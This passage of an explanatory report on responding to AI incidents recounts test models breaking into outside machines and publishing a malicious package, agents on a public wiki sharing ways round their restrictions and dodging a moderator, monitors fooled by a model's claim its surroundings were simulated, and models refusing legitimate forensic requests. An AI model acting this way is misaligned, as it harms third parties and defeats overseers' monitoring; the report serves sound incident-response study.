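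We can't estimate from these cases how often victims notice an AI intruder. Anthropic was searching for incidents that nobody had reported to it, so it was likely to find victims who were unaware. Claude had also got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and organisations with such weaknesses may not watch their logs closely either. Hugging Face, in contrast, had a security team and automated triage. A response group should expect large technology companies to notice some intrusions themselves and be ready to tell smaller organisations that they have had one.

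Anthropic's first search, in July, was also incomplete. An AI agent did much of the searching and missed a batch of runs with internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering records for METR, which was about to investigate. On 9 September Anthropic announced a fourth incident, which had happened in January 2026 during a test of an early Claude Opus 4.6.

In that incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, making the exercise impossible to solve. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the model tried to abandon the task, was prevented by a fault in the test software, and tried seven more times. It then found a way onto the internet and broke into a third party's machine, where it read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model had used up its text allowance, and Anthropic did not find out about the incident for about seven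 months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the July search provided, though Anthropic was again using its own model to check its own records.

AI reviewers can also miss an incident in logs they do read, if they accept the model's account of its situation. Anthropic tested whether some of its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the three incidents it had announced in July. They would have missed the one with the malicious package, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated and the monitors accepted this. When a developer reports that it has searched its logs and found nothing more, responders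 should ask which logs it searched and whether the reviewer saw the model's actions or mainly its explanations.

### Who removed Claude's package

PyPI removed the malicious package about an hour after Claude published it, well before Anthropic knew that the package existed. Anthropic attributes the removal to PyPI's automatic security systems. By then, 15 outside systems had downloaded and run the package. In September, Anthropic said it believed that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware.

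The "automatic" removal may still have depended on people outside PyPI. Reports from the registry's pool of trusted reporters can trigger a quarantine without waiting for its staff. PyPI handled malware in another package, telnyx, this way earlier in 2026. Anthropic has not said whether such a report triggered the removal of Claude's package.

Anthropic also withheld the package's name and the date. Corgea, a security company, says the package was probably anthropickit, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. OSV's public catalogue entry, *Malicious code in anthropickit (PyPI)* (2026), dates from 14 June and is based on a report from Amazon's scanner. If Corgea is right, defenders had listed the package as malware more than six weeks before Anthropic's announcement.

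The catalogue entry lists the files and passwords the code collected and where it sent them. That is enough for a defender to block the package, but it does not identify an author. The defenders did their job quickly and had no obvious reason to suspect that the malware came from a safety test.

### Agents on public websites

A website moderator saw signs of OpenAI's wandering agents more than a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 24 May 2026 agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. According to Willison's timeline, the moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Two weeks later the agents' activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June they had noticed someone deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

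The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July. Willison presumes OpenAI shut the agents down, but the task they were working on may have ended.

Nobody publicly explained the edits until Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader who now does AI research, found them. They told Reuters that they were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents in late August when they found more than 15,000 edits on the wiki. The agents had identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to a timed research task and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the researchers published their findings on 4 September, and a spokesperson said it was unrelated to Hugging Face.

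Other volunteers joined in within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord. The group's members say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

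Most of these discoveries consist of a few posts, and many remain unconfirmed. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote but usually cannot tell who ran them. A company's name in a post is only a lead, since anyone can write on an open wiki and pretend to be an agent. By 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

Still, the case is encouraging for volunteers. Two people with a good idea of what to look for found something the company responsible had not told the public about, and a larger group could extend the search in an afternoon. The moderator had much of the evidence in June and reasonably took it for spam, though ordinary spam rarely includes answers to a test or a warning to other posters about the moderator's deletions. An easy improvement would be for a response group to send website administrators a short description of agent activity, with examples and an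 address for reports.

### Harmful answers and conduct inside a laboratory

Outsiders can often notice an intrusion or a harmful answer because it shows up on their own computers. They almost never see what a model does inside an AI lab.

The best numbers on bad answers come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, the figure cited earlier, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The generative AI monitors also gave more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

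The 38.3% covers both Microsoft's own engineers and its customers, so it does not measure detection by outsiders alone. Most of the incidents were ordinary faults, such as slow service or a failed deployment, that may have harmed nobody. But the reasons for the gap are useful. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. Such tools can easily count failed requests but are much worse at recognising a fluent answer that is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that users often reported those cases. Monitors may well have improved since early 2024.

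Users see only their own conversations, so they may not know whether they have found a repeatable flaw or a single odd answer. Some harmful answers also look fine to the person who receives them. A patient who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot may follow the advice because she cannot check it, and a pharmacist may be the first to notice. User reports are therefore most valuable when someone collects them in one place and can see when several describe the same problem.

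The intended victims of AI misuse often notice it themselves, as the Ferrari executive and the staff at DNB Bank did. Outsiders know much less about the frauds that nobody questioned.

Even alarming behaviour may leave nothing for an outsider to find if it happens inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server on 12 May. The public learned of this in August, when the company described it at Black Hat, and probably would never have learned of it if other agents hadn't later broken into Hugging Face. Outsiders could see the DseWiki agents only because those agents had used somebody else's website.

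Outsiders also depend on the laboratory's explanation of an incident. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model fails to act as its developers intend. In September, after studying the incidents more closely, it withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed and described the models' conduct as reckless. Nobody outside the company could have corrected the first account in the meantime, because Anthropic held the transcripts.

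Independent evaluators are the main exception, because they run models themselves and keep their own logs. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Volunteers can run similar tests on released models, but for unreleased models they have to rely on evaluators with access or employees willing to report what they have seen.

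## Checking reports and analysing the evidence

Most reports that reach a response team are mistaken, already known or too minor to act on, but somebody has to read them to find out. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) says that HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other organisations, finds only about a quarter of its submissions valid. A volunteer group that accepts reports from anyone should expect to reject most of them too.

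Triage goes faster if the team starts with the questions that are cheapest to answer:

1. Is the report complete? A triager checks that it contains enough to test, and asks the reporter for anything missing.
2. Can someone reproduce it? A second person follows the steps and tries to make the failure happen again.
3. Is it new? The triager searches earlier reports and merges duplicates.
4. How severe is it? The team judges who could be hurt, how badly and how soon.

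Responders should handle reports of ongoing harm before other reports. If a hospital reports that a chatbot is giving patients incorrect dosage information, a responder should phone the hospital before anyone tries to reproduce the answer.

The curl project shows how much work these questions take. Its free data-transfer software runs in phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps thirty billion installations. In September 2025 its security team had seven experienced maintainers. They usually answered a new report within an hour, but checking it took from hours to several days, according to the project founder's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). The team grades severity as low, medium, high or critical. It rejects the numerical scores that much of the industry uses, because the maintainers think those scores miss too many relevant factors and already find it hard to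 choose between four levels.

Severity is even harder to judge for an AI flaw, because it depends on where people use the model. An invented drug dose matters far more in a hospital than in a short story. Even a rare failure can hurt many people. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a service that gives a million answers a day gives 100 bad ones daily. It is also hard to tell whether a flaw is new. The same trick often works on models from several developers, so two reports about different products may describe one flaw.

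Organisers tried large-scale triage of AI flaws at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports in two days. Judges checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. They sent most reports back after the quick check, usually because the participant had shown a single example of a known kind of failure. Every language model gives some bad answers, so one example doesn't show a systematic problem.

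Participants used to hunting software vulnerabilities found this frustrating, so the judges began paying $50 for a single interesting example and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. The $50 prize attracted so many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards, often by disguising what the user wants) that the judges stopped paying it for them after the first day. One security engineer complained about both rules, discussed them with the judges, and eventually earned $2,350, mostly for evidence of systematic flaws. Volunteers can learn to write good AI reports quickly, but only if someone is available to teach them.

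### Reproducing an AI failure

Other people could examine the same XZ files as Freund, but a harmful answer from a language model may be hard to reproduce. The model's output is usually partly random, so the same question may produce a harmful answer once and good answers the next nine times. Some services let users reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but even at the lowest setting, answers can differ slightly because of how the provider's servers process requests.

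Suppose a flaw appears in one try out of fifty. A triager who tries ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.98 to the power of ten) and may wrongly close the report. She needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If she doesn't see it in any of the 149, it probably appears in fewer than 2% of tries, but it may still exist.

She may also be testing a different system from the one that failed. Providers can update a model without changing its name, and deployers can change the instructions they give it or the filter that checks its answers. At DEF CON, the judges discovered while processing reports that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they expected. The filter should have blocked a flagged answer outright, but it prompted OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse. Participants could not see this setup, though it made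 their jailbreaks more likely to work.

The provider's logs would often settle the matter. They can show which version answered, what hidden instructions it received and what its tools returned, while a user normally sees only her side of the conversation. An outside triager therefore depends on what the reporter saved at the time. A usable report records:

- the model's name and exact version, its mode (such as extended reasoning), and whether the reporter used the website, a programming interface or another company's product;
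- the date, time and country, since providers may run different versions or apply different rules in different places;
- the temperature and other settings, any instructions the reporter can see, and any connected tools or files;
- the full exchange from the first message, as text, with any identification number the service gave it so that the provider can find its own log;
- how many times the reporter tried and how many tries failed, with the successful ones kept as well;
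- what the system should have done instead, and who was or could be harmed.

Reporters often omit these details because nobody asks for them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that most collected only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they also needed the version, the access channel and the location. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Longer forms put people off, so the researchers built one with six required questions that shows further questions only when they are relevant.

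The number of successful tries matters because a reporter can make a rare failure look common by sending only the bad answers. The DEF CON organisers prevented this by recording every prompt and answer, and spot checks showed that some participants' arguments did not match their own data. A volunteer group without such a system can ask for the full record and repeat a sample of the tries.

An important exception to saving everything is images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in many countries, even as evidence. AI-generated images may count. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on this. A group should tell people not to send such images and refer them to an authorised hotline.

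### One incident or many

The volunteer editors of the AI Incident Database also have to recognise duplicates, but they work mostly from news stories and court documents. By 2024 they had grouped more than 3,000 reports into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains how they decide which reports belong to the same incident.

The editors can treat a later case as a *variant* of a known incident if it has the same causes, involves the same systems and produces similar harm. This suits a translation program that makes the same sexist error for thousands of users. Crashes are harder to classify because public reports often lack the technical details an editor would need to separate them. The database has separate entries for some accidents involving the same models of car, but one entry covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed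 more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the faulty components came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. The editors recorded this as one incident rather than one for each family. They treat long disinformation campaigns in much the same way, but give a single fake its own entry if it attracts enough reporting, as they did with a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

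These choices are sensible for a searchable archive, but they make the number of entries a poor guide to the number of victims. A response group that wants to know how many people a failure has hurt must count them itself.

Other facts stay uncertain wherever the editors draw the boundaries. A company may know which version of its model was running but not publish it. Sometimes nobody knows, because the system never recorded the relevant data or someone destroyed the logs. More evidence may not settle whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, because that is a judgement about events that did not take place.

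In one classification scheme used with the database, annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and record the passage and reasoning behind the label, so that someone with better evidence can revise it later. Incident responders could do the same in their notes with almost no extra work. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could have marked the involvement of AI agents as known and every theory about which model powered them as potential.

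### The flood of machine-written reports

By 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot to find a vulnerability in curl and submit whatever it wrote. Some reports described functions that did not exist and included invented crash logs. Stenberg's *The pressure* and earlier posts say that the curl team had confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities in earlier years, but less than 5% in 2025. The project was receiving only three or four reports a week in September 2025, but a single report could occupy several maintainers for days.

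Stenberg tried several remedies. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, he also banned offenders, who could return the next day with new accounts, and ridiculed some in public, which helped a little. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reported that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. At the end of that month curl closed its bug bounty, which had paid people more than $100,000 for reporting 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

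The relief lasted about a month. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and in a bad week in October it got about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026). But the reports were much better. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since spring. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate, though far too long.

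It is hard to say how much ending the bounty contributed, because reporters gained better AI models at about the same time and curl also switched reporting platforms for a month before going back to HackerOne. Bounties can't fully explain the earlier flood of reports, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid them and saw no similar rise in HackerOne's figures. The volume of reports came back without any payment, so a volunteer group can't assume that offering no reward will keep the number of reports low.

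Other organisations saw the same growth. At Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, the share of reports whose authors said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring (*The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*, 2026). HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and its third-quarter volume was 130% above the previous year's.

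Rice stresses that the share of valid reports at HackerOne held steady as submissions grew up to March. But triagers have to read the invalid reports too, and by his figures there were about 35,000 of those that month, up from about 20,000 a year before. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* gives a gloomier account of Bugcrowd, a rival platform, where submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March and most were false or poor. Most of HackerOne's submissions were invalid too, so the two platforms differ less than these accounts suggest.

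### Real vulnerabilities among the reports

Nobody can safely ignore AI-written reports, because they include many real vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that engineers at the security company Aisle had used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl later published, more than any other group or person has found in the project. In November he mentioned that Anthropic had recently found a high-severity vulnerability. As of May, curl had published none that serious since October 2023.

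AI tools are less good at judging what they have found. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

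The scanner's one wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Only 11% of the vulnerabilities the scanner reported were real, but 91% of its findings identified something worth fixing. An AI response group will face the same ambiguity about what counts as a "real" report. It should decide beforehand whether "real" means that the model did what the reporter describes or that the behaviour could hurt somebody.

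Because of the volume of reports, curl also asked outsiders to help with triage. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that more than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. A maintainer marks each new report for assessment, and anyone may comment before the team decides. Attackers can also read public reports, so curl still keeps the serious ones private. A group dealing with AI flaws could make less of its work public, because anyone may be able to use a published jailbreak immediately and a report may contain somebody's private conversation.

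HackerOne relies more on machines. Its AI agents close clear duplicates, spam and irrelevant reports, and now process nearly half of all submissions. They match or beat the company's human analysts on these simpler decisions, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). If a researcher comments on a report that an agent has closed, a person reviews it. HackerOne also requires proof of identity before anyone can submit to a programme that pays. In October its triagers checked 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, despite near-record volume.

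### What a filter saves and loses

Reports cost much less to produce than to check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

In a hypothetical example, a volunteer group receives 1,000 reports, of which 5% are real, and a triager needs half an hour to check each one. The group installs an automatic filter that keeps 90% of the real reports and rejects 80% of the false ones.

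| | Real | False | Total | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Kept by the filter | 45 | 190 | 235 | 117.5 |
| Rejected by the filter | 5 | 760 | 765 | 0 |

The filter saves 382.5 hours, nearly ten weeks of full-time work for one person, but it loses five real reports. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those reports describe. Losing five reports of cosmetic errors would hardly matter, but one of the lost reports might be the only warning that an agent is breaking into hospitals.

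Rereading a random tenth of the rejected reports would take about 38 hours and find an average of 0.5 real reports. This is a poor way to recover real reports that were wrongly rejected, though over several months it would show whether the filter is getting worse. It is better to send any report of present danger straight to a person and let reporters appeal, as HackerOne does.

The same filter discards more real reports as the share of real reports rises. If 25% of the 1,000 reports were real, it would leave 375 to read and discard 25 real ones. A group that installed a strict filter to deal with the slop reports of 2025 should have tested it again by the summer of 2026.

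### Refusals during forensic work

AI can also help responders understand a confirmed attack. After the July break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and the code used to break in.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the stolen credentials, extracted indicators of compromise (traces that other defenders can search for) and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, while the company would normally have expected it to take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

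Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused legitimate requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and were more likely to refuse when the students said they were authorised defenders. The students needed to study attacks for the same reasons as Hugging Face, although the contest wasn't a real break-in.

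Some of these refusals are defensible. A provider sees text and an account, and an intruder can paste in the same log as a responder and ask what it reveals about the network. If claiming to be a defender were enough to get help, attackers would make the claim too. Providers therefore have reason to give the claim little weight, but not to treat honest defenders with more suspicion for explaining themselves.

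Refusals are most useful on models stronger than anything an attacker can download. Refusing to analyse logs achieves less, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face and attackers can use it too. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Hugging Face was more cautious and said its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. The attack can't show whether such safeguards stop ordinary criminals, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test.

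### Vetted access and unaffiliated volunteers

Providers can reduce the problem by verifying a user's identity and then relaxing the safeguards for that account. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, which is open to applications from individuals. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more selective. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, but gave chosen organisations access so that they could secure their own software. It also offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

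With OSS-Scanner, volunteers get scan results without having access to the model. A curl maintainer applied through a public request on GitHub, and Anthropic ran the scan on its own machines. This works for finding vulnerabilities in public code, but a hospital could not publish its logs to have them analysed in the same way.

A volunteer who maintains an important open-source project therefore has a reasonable chance of getting help. A volunteer who helps strangers after break-ins has no project to enrol and perhaps no employer to support her application. OpenAI's route for individuals looks the most promising for her, but approval may not cover the strongest models, and verifying her identity doesn't establish that the victim has agreed to let her upload its logs.

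A response group should apply before it has an incident to investigate, and name the members who will use the account. It should apply as an organisation if the provider allows this. Hugging Face also advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves. Few volunteer groups own suitable machines, and if they rent them, the hosting company will hold the victim's data. When the victim has the hardware, the group can help run the model there and tell the victim's staff what to look for, without taking a copy of the logs.

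## Telling developers and authorities

Once responders have confirmed a flaw, they have to tell the people who can fix it without telling everyone who might exploit it. Security researchers usually do this through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a system first and publishing once a fix is ready or a deadline passes. It normally goes like this:

1. The finder writes to the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
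2. The maker confirms it, and the two agree on a publication date. Many researchers allow 90 days.
3. If other makers have the same flaw, the finder or a neutral coordinator tells them as well.
4. The makers release their fixes, preferably on the same day, because attackers can study one maker's fix to learn how to attack the others.
5. The finder publishes the details after users have had time to install the fix.

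Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret for years by never finishing the fix.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Most computers leave these lookups to a resolver, a server that queries other servers for the address and stores the answer. Each query carried a random number between 0 and 65,535, and the resolver accepted the first reply with the right number. An attacker could send forged replies with guessed numbers, but if the real reply arrived first, the resolver stored it, often for a day, and the attacker had to wait before trying again.

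Kaminsky found a way to try again immediately. The attacker asks the resolver for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each name starts a new race, and a forged reply that wins can also redirect all of example.com. If 100 guesses arrive before each real reply, the attacker has an even chance of winning within about 450 races, which could take seconds. If the domain belonged to a bank, everyone using that resolver would then reach the attacker's server when they typed in the bank's address.

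Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who had long worked on BIND, the most widely used DNS server software, about the flaw. On 31 March, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed to release fixes on the same day. Microsoft, Cisco, the makers of BIND and other vendors released theirs on 8 July. The CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, published an advisory.

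Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference in early August, which would have given administrators about 30 days to install the patches. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then. Some experts doubted that the flaw was new, so Kaminsky briefed a few of them in confidence, including Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano. On 21 July, 13 days after the patches were released, another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a guess that was largely right. Matasano then posted the full explanation, which it had written in advance. It soon took the post down, but copies had spread, and working attack code was public within days.

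The plan worked as well as it did because a small number of vendors made most of the affected software, one change protected all of it, and everyone kept to the same date. The change was to send each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel on the computer. A forger now had to guess the port as well, which raised the number of possible combinations to as many as about four billion. The patch also revealed little about the flaw, because random ports protect against many kinds of forged reply. Daniel J. Bernstein had built them into his own DNS software years earlier.

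Secrecy had drawbacks. For more than three months after the meeting, nearly everyone outside the group was exposed without knowing it. Then administrators had to install an urgent patch without knowing why they needed it, and many waited. Of the resolvers that people tested on Kaminsky's website, 86% were vulnerable in the first days after the patch's release and 52% were still vulnerable around the time of the leak. The company that leaked the details had learned them from the briefings Kaminsky gave to win over the doubters.

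The secrecy was still worth it, because if Kaminsky had published in January, attackers would have had the details before anyone had a patch. But the patch was only a partial fix. In August the Russian physicist Evgeniy Polyakov fooled a patched server in about ten hours over a very fast connection.

### Would the same plan work for an AI flaw?

Only a few companies make the strongest closed models, so the number of vendors is not a problem. These companies can also change a model on their own servers, so users don't have to install anything.

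The number grows quickly when a flaw also affects open-weight models, or the products that deployers build around a model. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the company Alt Security had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants work with other computer systems. Makers had fixed the five vulnerabilities that Alt Security had publicly identified, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Researchers often publish only after a fix, so this difference doesn't prove that publicity gets flaws fixed. The case shows how hard it is to coordinate when a protocol has many users and no single patch would protect them all.

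A complete fix is also less likely. A developer can train a model to refuse a jailbreak, or can add a filter that recognises it, but a reworded version may still work. Suppose a filter cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 1%. An attacker who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account. The DNS patch was incomplete too, but it made each guess tens of thousands of times less likely to succeed. The finder and the developer should therefore agree in advance on how they will measure a fix and what result is good enough.

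Some flaws share a cause that takes longer to remove. In May 2026 Anthropic told researchers that it was working on a broader fix for tricks that got its coding tool, Claude Code, to run commands without the user's permission. It still welcomed reports of these tricks but expected to close many as duplicates. This is reasonable if the broader fix arrives, but researchers whose reports are closed this way should ask when it is due.

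A shared release date matters less for closed models, because companies change them on their own servers and attackers get no patch to study. It still matters when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, since the first company to describe it exposes the others to attack.

Deadlines also depend on how fast people can fix flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them (about 12%). Some reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have patched other flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, when AI can find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, many deadlines will pass before a patch is ready.

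Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing the DNS flaw was, because somebody had to write software to exploit Kaminsky's discovery, whereas anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chatbot. This is a reason to withhold the prompt, though users may still need a warning. A responder can decide what to publish by asking who would gain from the details. If a chatbot gives patients the wrong dose of a drug, publishing the exact question helps patients and barely helps attackers, so the warning should go out at once. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, the responder can publicly name the affected models and the kind of harm, but send the prompt only to the developers. She should have advice for users ready from the first day, because the details may leak, as those of the DNS flaw did in 2008.

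### Standard reports, safe harbour and a coordinating centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argued that developers' own testing misses too much, and it made three proposals. The first was a standard form for AI flaw reports, with shared rules of conduct for the people who file them. The second was that developers accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who research in good faith within stated rules. The third was a coordinating centre to pass each report to everyone it concerns, which may include several developers and the companies that deploy their models.

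The third proposal most directly addresses the differences from 2008. Kaminsky knew whom to call, and Vixie could bring the right people together. But a pharmacist who finds a dangerous answer in one chatbot has no practical way to tell every company whose model might give the same answer.

The reporting form is furthest along, since members of the same research group have already built one, FLARE-AI. The centre seems least advanced. The Open Secure AI Alliance's planned exchange would do part of the centre's work, but only for threats that involve agents. The CERT Coordination Center can contact several vendors about a software vulnerability, but a chatbot that invents drug doses is a different kind of problem.

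Anthropic has gone some way towards the second proposal. Its bug bounty, which HackerOne hosts, pays for reports of vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. But the bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and invented facts, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. The rules don't make clear whether the promise not to take legal action covers those reports.

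The safe harbour has other limits. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. It promises not to sue but doesn't promise to leave the researcher's account open, which matters to someone whose work depends on access to the model. HackerOne's programme records include a field for a separate AI safe harbour, which is empty in Anthropic's May 2026 entry.

Researchers also have to keep a vulnerability secret until Anthropic gives written permission to publish, and the bounty rules set no deadline for that permission. But when Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it publishes the details once a disclosure window closes, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Outsiders who find flaws in Anthropic's systems should get a similar deadline.

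Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks through a separate programme. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that consistently gets past the model's safeguards on many topics, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It mainly wanted jailbreaks that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and participants tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. This is a good way to find the most dangerous jailbreaks, but it does not help the pharmacist.

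### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 tested how far a researcher can go and still claim to act in good faith. Cathedral is a cybersecurity startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems through vulnerabilities in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) retold the story from The Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

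Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's bug bounty. It argued that if weaknesses in ordinary office software could expose one of the most advanced companies in the world, every American company should take notice. It also said it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The researchers had reached business contacts and some basic account records, but no conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. The company added that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done.

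The Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

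Cathedral's finding was real and useful, but on the public facts it probably went beyond what Anthropic had permitted. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that its service providers own or run, and researchers are supposed to follow those providers' own rules. Anthropic couldn't give permission on their behalf, and its promise not to sue wouldn't stop a provider from suing. The bounty rules also forbid using a vulnerability more than is needed to prove that it exists, and researchers are supposed to avoid reading data. An agent that has shown it can open the salary records doesn't need to go on to Slack to prove the vulnerability.

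Anthropic's most serious accusation, that Cathedral concealed some of its activity, is harder to judge. The evidence is in the logs of Anthropic, its suppliers and Cathedral's agents, and no independent party has published a comparison of them. Both sides also had money at stake. Cathedral sells protection against attacks like this one, and Anthropic was less than a month from its stock market debut. One of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. None of this shows that either side is lying, but it is a good reason not to let the company being tested be the only judge of whether the testers acted in good faith.

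Volunteers can avoid most of this trouble. Anthropic requires testers to mark their traffic with their HackerOne name so its staff can tell a test from an attack. A volunteer should mark her traffic too where possible, get written permission from each system's owner, and stop at the first proof of access. If she uses an AI agent, she should restrict it to approved systems before it starts, because it may get much further overnight than she intended. She should also keep the agent's complete log and give it to the company.

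### What the law requires developers to report

Three laws set deadlines for developers. None of them obliges a volunteer to report anything.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
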